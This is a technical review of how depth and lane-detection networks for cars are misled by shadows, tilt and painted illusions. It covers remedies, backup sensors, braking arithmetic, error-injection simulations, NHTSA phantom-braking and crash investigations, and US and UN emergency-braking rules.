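Zhang and colleagues developed a method called MIDA to make lane detection more robust to misleading patterns. It starts with images where the detector scores below average. An attention map shows which parts of each image the detector responds to strongly or weakly. The method finds places where this map disagrees with the true lane markings, cuts out those patches and blends them into other training images. The detector then has to find the real markings among patches like those it previously got wrong.

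This raised the accuracy of two lane detectors by an average of 4.23%, compared with 1.24% for common alternatives such as blanking out random patches, changing colours or blending whole images.

For vision-language models, MIDA also adds a short text before each question. An optimisation procedure selects the wording to direct the model towards things affecting the road. The answer scores of two models rose by 3.82%, which is more than the 2.38 and 1.39 points by which the misleading patterns had lowered them. Some of the gain must therefore come from generally better answers rather than from resistance to the patterns.

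The method also gave the best results under snow, blur and image noise, so it works on more than the patterns in LanEvil++. A stricter test of whether it reduces reliance on line-like shapes would leave one kind of pattern, such as fence shadows, out of the hard examples and then test on it.

The closest figures on lost performance with real images come from a separate experiment without MIDA. Zhang and colleagues took detectors trained on real roads and fine-tuned them on their own ordinary simulated images. This raised F1 on LanEvil++ by 8.69 to 14.58 points and lowered it on real test images by 0.54 to 1.37 points.

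Giving extra training weight to the regions where a model fails can also backfire. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Depth Anything V2 on indoor images, with extra weight on regions near object boundaries, where the model often failed. On the training images, the error in those regions was 0.173, compared with 0.312 under ordinary fine-tuning. On new images, the error at boundaries was 0.020 higher than when they put the same extra weight on random regions. Smaller weights did less damage, but no setting helped. The model had apparently learned those particular regions instead of a better rule for boundaries.

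### Flattening false relief

Nguyen and colleagues tried to stop Depth Anything V2 from producing false holes and bumps on painted surfaces. Their method, Grounded Self-Distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. Training changes only about 4 million weights added to the student, equal to 1.2% of the original network's size.

The student receives a full photograph and a crop of the painted area. Inside the painting, the loss penalises bends in the depth map and favours simple shapes that continue the surrounding ground or wall. Outside the painting, the loss keeps the student's depth map close to the teacher's. The training data also include ordinary street scenes so that the student doesn't learn to flatten everything.

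The false-relief score, DCS, fell from 995 to 59, close to the 54 for plain surfaces. The loss penalises nearly the same bends that the score measures, so a large drop is unsurprising. Comparing other versions shows why the score isn't enough by itself. The last column gives the share of pairs of image points for which the model correctly picked the nearer one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training method | False relief (DCS) | Nearer point correct |
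|---|---|---|
| Preserving the surroundings only | 989 | 97.1% |
| Flattening the painting only | 43 | 94.0% |
| Both | 59 | 96.1% |
| Retraining the encoder directly | 28 | 58.5% |

Retraining the encoder, the first part of the network, gave the flattest depth estimates for paintings but nearly destroyed the model's general ability to estimate depth. The full method lowered the score on this test by about one percentage point and left the error on KITTI almost unchanged, at 0.342 compared with 0.341.

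The share of pixels with large errors fell from 30.6% to 6.6% on illusions collected by Yao and colleagues, which weren't part of the training. This is better evidence that the student learned something general. The method also transferred to two other depth models, though it reduced their false relief by only about 44%.

These are still mostly flat pictures, like the ones in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues note that they haven't tested potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. This gap is important because a model that has learned not to treat a painted hole as an obstacle could also miss a real hole that looks the same.

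### Changing the training images

Most augmentation, the practice of altering training images to add variety, does little to reduce reliance on position or shadows. *Towards Better Data Exploitation in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) reports that many methods only mirror the images and vary their colours. A mirrored car stays at the same height in the image and keeps its shadow.

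Peng and colleagues designed an augmentation to weaken the link between height in the image and distance. It joins the top of one image to the bottom of another and swaps the two parts half the time, so road can appear above sky. This works with stereo training because matching points in the left and right images differ only in horizontal position. The error on KITTI fell from 0.107 to 0.102, whereas randomly erasing patches raised it to 0.115.

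A lower error on KITTI doesn't show that the network relies less on position, because greater variety could have helped in other ways. Pasting cars into images, as Van Dijk and de Croon did, would test this directly. If the augmentation worked as intended, the network should respond more when a car changes size without moving.

Other results on position are mixed. *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) reports that cropping vertically, rearranging tiles, erasing patches and rescaling each failed to improve a standard network when used alone. It suggests that they work better in combination, because too much of any one weakens the cues the network normally uses. *Global-Local Path Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation with Vertical CutDepth* (2022) instead uses an augmentation that deliberately preserves vertical position because networks use it, and reports better predictions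 as a result. Developers who judge an augmentation only by its benchmark score may therefore strengthen the network's reliance on position.

For roll, Tang and colleagues compared random rotation with two other methods. One estimates each image's tilt and levels the image before predicting depth. The other trains the network on extra tasks whose answers don't change with rotation, such as matching shadows to objects. The table gives the average relative error across the five datasets.

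| Method | Upright | Rotated up to 15° | Rotated up to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.135 |
| Random rotation in training | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.119 |
| Levelling before prediction | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.112 |
| Rotation, levelling and extra tasks | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.106 |

Without levelling, the extra tasks and random rotation together gave an error of 0.114 on the most strongly rotated images, so they explain only part of the final result. On KITTI, levelling alone reduced the error from 0.124 to 0.087, and adding the other measures reduced it only to 0.086. Levelling leaves the network's assumption about the horizon in place and makes the image fit it. That may be good enough for a car, which can measure its own tilt with a motion sensor.

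The equivalent for shadows would be to paste objects into training images both with and without shadows, and to add shadows with no object. The training images would then include all four combinations from the invented example, so a dark patch would no longer be a reliable sign of an obstacle. Each pasted object would need a correct distance in the training data, or a matching copy in the second stereo image. The objects should also vary widely, since a network trained only on cars without shadows might still miss a fridge.

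The cost to ordinary accuracy may be small, since adding cars without shadows did not lower the scores of Parihar and colleagues' detector.

Removing shadows from the camera image before the network processes it is riskier. It could help a lane detector that confuses shadows with markings, but it would deprive a network like MonoDepth of the cue it uses to detect many obstacles, unless the network had also learned from images without shadows. The removal software might also misclassify a black tyre on the road as a shadow and erase it.

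### What can another measurement check?

A second camera can detect an obstacle whether or not it has a shadow. Suppose a network merges an obstacle with the road, so that a point at height h on the obstacle gets the distance of the road visible behind it. For an obstacle at distance Z and a camera at height Y, the true disparity is larger than the one for the road by

Δd = bfh/(YZ)

With the camera spacing and focal length from the earlier stereo example and a camera height of 1.65 metres, a point 80 centimetres up a fridge 20 metres away differs from the road by 9.2 pixels, which is easy to measure. The top of an object 10 centimetres high differs by only 1.1 pixels at the same distance and by less than half a pixel at 50 metres, so stereo can miss low objects. It also has trouble with plain surfaces, which have no detail to match, and with glass and mirrors.

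Several frames from one moving camera provide a similar check, but a weaker one over short intervals. If the car drives 1.5 metres towards the fridge, the same point moves about 1.2 pixels more than the road would. Driving further makes the difference clearer but leaves less time to react. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle is still and requires an accurate estimate of the car's own movement.

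Lidar times the return of laser pulses, so it doesn't need daylight or a dark edge. But its measurements are sparse. Neighbouring scan lines 0.4 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a low object can fall between them. Fog and heavy rain scatter the light, and very dark surfaces may return too little of it to detect. Ali and colleagues note that standard depth sensors also fail on mirrors and transparent objects.

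Radar uses radio echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding, and it works in the dark and in most weather. It is poor at locating objects precisely from side to side or in height. A stopped car can be hard to tell apart from a sign or a bridge, and software that discards echoes from stationary objects to avoid false alarms may discard the car too.

None of these sensors changes how the camera network works. They help only if the combined system gives enough weight to the second measurement when the two differ. Yao and colleagues tried to do this by using a vision-language model to estimate whether the stereo or the single-image estimate is more reliable in each part of a scene. On transparent objects, their method had large errors on 36.5% of pixels, compared with 47.5% for RAFT-Stereo. On flat pictures and screens, it had large errors on 3.6%,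 slightly worse than RAFT-Stereo's 3.0%.

A combined system that learns from ordinary drives could develop the same problem as GUP Net with learned weights. If the camera estimate is nearly always right in the training data, training does little to make the network use the other sensor. Researchers could test for this by giving the system an image in which the camera network misses the fridge, along with stereo or lidar data that clearly contain it.

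## What do these failures mean for safety on the road?

An error in a depth map can cause harm only if it changes how the car brakes or steers. The possible harm then depends on how long the error lasts, how fast the car is going and how closely someone is following.

### Detecting an obstacle half a second late

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres every second. Hard braking on dry asphalt slows it by about 7 metres per second every second, so it needs

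v²/(2a) = 27.8²/(2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres

to stop, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. Suppose the software starts braking exactly 55 metres from a stationary obstacle, so that the car stops just in time. If it detects the obstacle half a second late, the car first covers another 13.9 metres at full speed. For a delay of t seconds, the speed at impact is

√(2avt)

which comes to 50 km/h here.

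| Delay | Extra distance at full speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.8 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.25 s | 6.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 13.9 m | 50 km/h |
| 1 s | 27.8 m | 71 km/h |

Even short delays matter because a car loses much of its speed in the last few metres of a stop. It needs 41 metres to slow from 100 to 50 km/h, but only 14 more to stop completely. Software that normally starts braking early has some margin for delay. Emergency braking has little, because engineers set it to start only when a crash is close, to avoid needless braking.

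Overestimating the distance to an obstacle delays braking, just as detecting it late does. In the earlier example, where the car's nose dips by 0.8 degrees, a system that used the position formula without correcting for the tilt would estimate 55 metres to an obstacle that was 38 metres away. If the tilt lasted, braking would start 17 metres too late and the car would hit the obstacle at about 56 km/h.

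A camera that takes 30 pictures a second gives the network 15 more chances to detect an obstacle in half a second. But if the network misses the obstacle because it has no contact shadow, these chances are far from independent, since the shadow is missing from every picture. The obstacle grows in the image as the car approaches, so the network may still detect it, but late.

The experiments with pasted objects can't show how much later a model would detect an object without a shadow, because they used still images. At 55 metres, the 20-centimetre gap under a car is less than 3 pixels high in KITTI's images. To find out whether a missing shadow delays braking at highway speed, researchers would have to repeat the shadow test with objects that look as small as a car at that distance.

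### Braking for nothing

If a car brakes for a false obstacle, the driver behind has to react. Suppose that driver starts braking r seconds later and then slows in exactly the same way. The gap between the two cars shrinks by

speed lost × r

If a car suddenly slows by 32 km/h, or 8.9 metres per second, a following driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds gets about 13 metres closer before reacting. At 100 km/h, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 56 metres, which is easily enough, but a driver half a second behind has only 14 metres and would use up nearly all of it.

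If the car in front brakes from 100 km/h to a complete stop, it uses up 42 metres of the same follower's gap. A follower that brakes less sharply than the car in front needs a larger gap. If the car slows at 7 metres per second every second and a truck behind it slows at only 5, the truck needs 22 metres more to stop. Its gap must then be 64 metres, or 2.3 seconds at 100 km/h.

A missed obstacle endangers the car's occupants and anyone in its path, no matter how carefully other people drive. Needless braking on an open highway usually causes a crash only if someone is following too closely or reacts slowly. The braking vehicle can also lose control if the road is snowy or the vehicle is a heavy truck.

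### Injecting errors into driving software

Two simulation studies measured what happens when driving software receives false information about its surroundings. The researchers inserted the errors directly, whereas in the tests with shadows and other lane illusions described earlier, the software misread the road on its own. The results therefore apply to a missed car whatever the cause.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested two common safety functions, adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The cruise control kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. The emergency brake acted when the time to collision, which is the distance to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, fell below 1.2 seconds. The study ran six traffic scenarios 120 times each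 without added errors, then repeated them while making real vehicles vanish, adding phantom ones, shifting distances or making detections flicker.

When the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Ganiuly and colleagues explain that the software treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared and began assessing the danger from scratch. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, which is longer than the shortest disappearances that caused a delay.

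| Error added | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead vanishes, highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Vehicle ahead vanishes, stop-and-go traffic | Gap under 1 metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors |
| Phantom obstacle, highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20%, highway | Braking 0.5 seconds late on average |
| Detections flicker from frame to frame | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

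None of the phantom obstacles led to a collision, but in 38.7% of the runs with false braking, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds, which Ganiuly and colleagues count as a serious risk of a rear-end crash.

These figures are rough. Ganiuly and colleagues write that braking without added errors never exceeded 6.0 metres per second squared, but also that it exceeded 6.5 in 4.8% of cases. They report emergency braking in 6.1% of those runs, although the brake was set to act when the time to collision fell to 1.2 seconds and it never fell below 1.6. They don't name the simulator.

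The collision rate also depends heavily on the simple emergency-braking rule. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared when a collision is 1.2 seconds away can stop in time only if it is closing in at 52 km/h or less. At 100 km/h, it would start braking 33 metres before a stationary obstacle and hit it at about 69 km/h, even with perfect perception, unless the cruise control had already slowed it. A better controller might avoid more collisions with the same missed detections.

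Ganiuly and colleagues then added safeguards to the software. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. This requirement suits brief errors, and the phantom obstacle had lasted less than 0.3 seconds in almost three-quarters of the false-braking cases. It would help much less with a shadow that looks like an obstacle, because the shadow stays on the road as the car approaches and could cause the same error in many consecutive frames.

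Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4%, while trips took 6.8% longer. But if a network never detects a fridge, there is no unstable detection to trigger this safeguard.

The second study is larger and describes its methods in more detail. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing a one-way street without traffic lights. Five vehicles with the right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. The car's software predicted when a gap would open between them and adjusted its speed to cross in the middle of that gap. The researchers completed 8,695 runs without added errors and 9,661 with one of six kinds of error added.

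| Kind of error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missed | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 times |
| All vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 times |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| All distances are off by the same proportion | 1.46 times (could be chance) |

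A little over 1% of runs without added errors ended in a collision, so odds 5.2 times as high mean that about 6% of runs end in one.

Those ratios probably understate the danger of an error that lasts. Each run used one of five error probabilities between 1% and 50%. For lasting errors, the software made a single random draw at the start of the run to determine whether the error would occur. The five probabilities average about 18%, so roughly four in five of the runs meant to have a lasting error had none. In the remaining conditions, the software drew again every 14.5 milliseconds, so a vehicle could vanish in one cycle and reappear in the next. A car that a network misses because it has no shadow would stay undetected for longer.

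Both studies found missed vehicles more dangerous than phantom ones. They differ on whether phantoms cause collisions, probably because the traffic situations differed. On a highway, a car that brakes for a phantom is mainly at risk of being hit from behind. At a junction, a phantom can make the software choose the wrong gap and drive into the path of a real vehicle.

Neither study can show how often shadows cause such errors on real roads. Nascimento and colleagues gave their software the simulator's own vehicle positions with some noise added, and Ganiuly and colleagues used a laser-based detector, so neither study tested how a camera network responds to shadows.

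### The US investigation into sudden braking

The largest collection of road reports that mention shadows comes from PE22002, an investigation by the US regulator NHTSA. NHTSA opened it on 16 February 2022, after owners complained that their Teslas had slowed suddenly with nothing in the way, a problem that became known as phantom braking. The investigation covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla.

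According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation, drivers typically described their cars losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many said this happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

NHTSA received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 from Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. The document also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle numbers but doesn't specify which reports that count covers. If it covers all of them, the reports came from about 0.5% of the cars, with an average of seven for each of those cars.

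NHTSA identified no crashes and judged that the braking did not reduce the distance to following vehicles enough to cause one. The arithmetic above broadly supports this. If a car slows by 10 to 20 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 metres. But the conclusion depends on following drivers keeping their distance. The reported decelerations also vary widely, from gentle braking (10 mph over three seconds) to nearly an emergency stop (20 mph in one second).

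The investigation covered cruise control and the more advanced assistance systems Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still require a driver to supervise. NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking separately because it runs all the time and comes with warning sounds and lights.

Tesla began to rely on cameras alone, without radar, in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with this change. If radar had previously stopped the software from acting on false obstacles in the camera image, removing it could explain a rise in needless braking. But this would be true whether the false obstacles came from shadows, heat shimmer or trucks in the next lane.

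New reports then fell sharply, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the investigation closed. Tesla had released two software updates targeting the problem in February and March 2022. The updates may have worked, but the number of complaints also depends on publicity. NHTSA observed that complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and related media reports. Owners may also have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it.

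NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case. It said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act later.

### Why the complaints don't show that shadows were the cause

Many people use cruise control on sunny highways, which nearly always have shadows on them. Many needless braking events would therefore happen near shadows even if shadows caused none of them.

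NHTSA writes that "many" complaints mentioned sunshine with shadows on the road, but it gives neither the share of complaints nor the share of driving in these conditions. Nobody can therefore calculate from its document how the rate of braking events with shadows compares with the rate without them. Suppose, for example, that drivers cover 80% of their cruise-control distance in sunshine with shadows on the road. If 80% of braking events also happen there, the rate per kilometre is the same with and without shadows. If 95% of them happen there, the rate is (95/80)/(5/20) = 4.75 times as high with shadows.

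Even a much higher rate would not prove that shadows were responsible. Sunshine also causes glare, reflections and shimmering air above hot asphalt. The software might also be reacting to the bridge, tree, sign or vehicle that casts the shadow. A driver whose car brakes on an empty road will look for an explanation, and a dark band across the asphalt is easier to notice and remember than a wrong speed limit in the car's map, which can't be seen through the windscreen.

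Truck drivers have also blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses, among other things, according to the trucking magazine Land Line in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026). It is especially hard to tell whether an overpass's shadow caused the braking, because the bridge is always there too. Bridges can produce misleading radar echoes, so a truck with radar might brake at the same place on a cloudy day.

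NHTSA has been investigating false emergency braking in some Freightliner trucks since May 2023. By then it had received 18 complaints, and in some cases the truck had stopped completely in its lane. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the investigation was still open. A complete stop is much more dangerous for the vehicles behind than the brief slowing in the Tesla complaints.

Another article in the magazine, *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* (2026), retells a driver's account of a truck that braked falsely on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. This shows that needless braking can be dangerous even without another vehicle nearby, but the account doesn't link the false braking to a shadow.

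Tesla or another manufacturer could test the shadow explanation by running its software on recordings of needless braking, first with the shadow left in and then with it removed. Engineers could also drive the same stretch of road repeatedly at noon, near sunset and under cloud. The bridges and signs would stay the same, though glare and temperature would still vary.

### The crash in Alabama

On 26 February 2025, a Tesla Model 3 left a straight two-lane road in Toney, Alabama, hit a tree and rolled over. The driver, who needed seven stitches in his chin, said that FSD had been steering and that he had no time to react. According to Carscoops (2025), videos from the car show bright sun and long shadows. Just after an oncoming vehicle passed, the car turned sharply left and hit the tree less than three seconds later.

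Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving veers off road, flips car in scary crash* (2025) suggested that the software might have mistaken the shadows for an obstacle, but called this "just speculation". Futurism noted that the car had driven over several tree shadows and that the cause was unclear. If the car had already crossed similar shadows without swerving, anyone blaming shadows alone would need to explain why it reacted to this one.

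The driver asked Tesla for the car's data. In the forum thread *Self driving cars are still decades away*, anonymous posters discuss a chart of speed, steering and braking that appears to come from this crash, although they don't name the crash. The chart includes steering torque, the twisting force on the wheel. Some argue that it shows the driver turning the wheel, which would have switched FSD off. Others doubt this and point to reports of similar swerves with the same software version.

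The videos show the car swerving off a sunlit road, but no published finding establishes whether the software or the driver turned the wheel. The crash is therefore not evidence that a shadow can make a car leave the road.

### Crashes into vehicles and obstacles

The road records on missed obstacles are much more serious. In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Thirteen were fatal, and the 211 crashes together caused 14 deaths and 49 injuries. The crashes include the collisions with emergency vehicles that prompted the investigation.

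NHTSA put much of the blame on the combination of software and inattentive drivers. In situations Autopilot could not handle, neither the system nor the driver reacted properly. In crashes where investigators knew how the driver had responded, 82% of drivers had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. By the arithmetic above, a car travelling at 100 km/h would still be going about 75 km/h after a full second of hard braking.

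In a separate investigation of FSD, NHTSA examined crashes in conditions that reduced the cameras' visibility. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated system for recognising such conditions might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified. A review of Tesla's responses found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

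The 25,900 reports of needless braking, with no crashes, and the 211 crashes, with 14 deaths, are not rates, so they can't show how dangerous each failure is. NHTSA selected the 211 cases because they were crashes, and it may never have received reports of missed obstacles that drivers avoided in time. The investigations also covered different cars and systems. The counts do fit the simulations, in which missed vehicles did more harm than phantom ones.

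None of this shows that missing shadows played a role. Poor visibility can hide the whole vehicle as well as the shadow beneath it, and Feldman and colleagues found that flashing lights can disrupt detection.

### How the US standard tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127, a US standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a car will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and brake automatically for an imminent collision with one at up to 90 mph. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

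These tests penalise late detection, but only of the objects they include. US federal regulations (eCFR) define a lead vehicle as a test device in the same lane, facing the same way. A system could pass without being able to detect a mattress, a fridge or a trailer standing across the lane.

The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) also includes two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, the kind road crews lay over holes. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared.

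The steel plate is a well-known problem for radar because metal reflects radio waves strongly. To a camera, it is also a flat patch that looks different from the road around it, so this test partly resembles a shadow test. But the test uses only one kind of patch, and a network that doesn't respond to a steel plate might still respond to the shadow of a bridge.

The test conditions exclude some of the situations that drivers complain about. Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux on the track, and testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun. The car also may not pass under bridges, gantries or overhead signs. These rules make tests repeatable, but they leave out the overpass shadows that truck drivers blame. The pedestrian tests in the dark come closest to removing a contact shadow, but they also change everything else in the image.

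A short track test can't rule out a rare error either. In the earlier example, a system braked for one shadow in 10,000 and met a shadow every 40 metres. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than that, testers would need about 30,000 shadows in a row without a false alarm, or 1,200 kilometres of driving. The shadows would also need to vary, since passing the same lamp post 30,000 times would show little about how the system handles the shadows of fences or bridges.

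These tests would not cover most of the braking in PE22002 even if the standard already applied, because the complaints concerned cruise control and related systems rather than emergency braking.

NHTSA has also proposed moving the rule's deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026. Despite the title, the extension is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. It reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

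A lawsuit by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, was also on hold as of spring 2026. The group's president had complained that the rule would needlessly frustrate drivers. The rule does involve a trade-off. A car has to start braking 55 metres before a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h, and about 116 metres before it at 145 km/h (90 mph). Software that must decide at longer range has fewer pixels to work with, so unless its perception improves, it has to accept more false alarms or more missed obstacles.

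### The international rules

UN Regulation 152 sets the requirements for automatic emergency braking on cars and light vans in Europe, Japan and many other countries. It has been in force since January 2020. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to have automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles ahead.

The regulation requires manufacturers to design systems that avoid braking when no collision is imminent. Manufacturers demonstrate this in a safety assessment, which must cover situations such as a car ahead turning off the road or a bend lined with guard rails. These situations include more everyday traffic than the two US tests, but they are defined by the position of objects and the path of the car, and none concerns light.

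For track tests, the regulation requires even lighting across the test area and excludes driving towards or away from a low sun. A strong shadow across the lane would arguably break the even-lighting rule. The tests are therefore designed to exclude the variation in lighting that an experimenter would add to study shadows.

ISO 21448, an industry standard from 2022, is more relevant to this problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise when nothing is broken and the software runs as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation. A depth network that misses a pale box with no dark lower edge is an example.

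Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a system's weaknesses. They then sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to shrink the hazardous groups. Shadows could be a triggering condition, but the standard describes a process and sets no shadow test or pass mark. A manufacturer can follow it without publishing which conditions it tried or how often its system failed.

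None of these three documents prescribes a test that changes the shadows while keeping the obstacle, the road and the car's speed the same. Such a test would need little new equipment. Testers could drive towards the same foam car with and without a lamp that brightens the road beneath it, and along an empty lane with and without a screen that casts a shadow across it.
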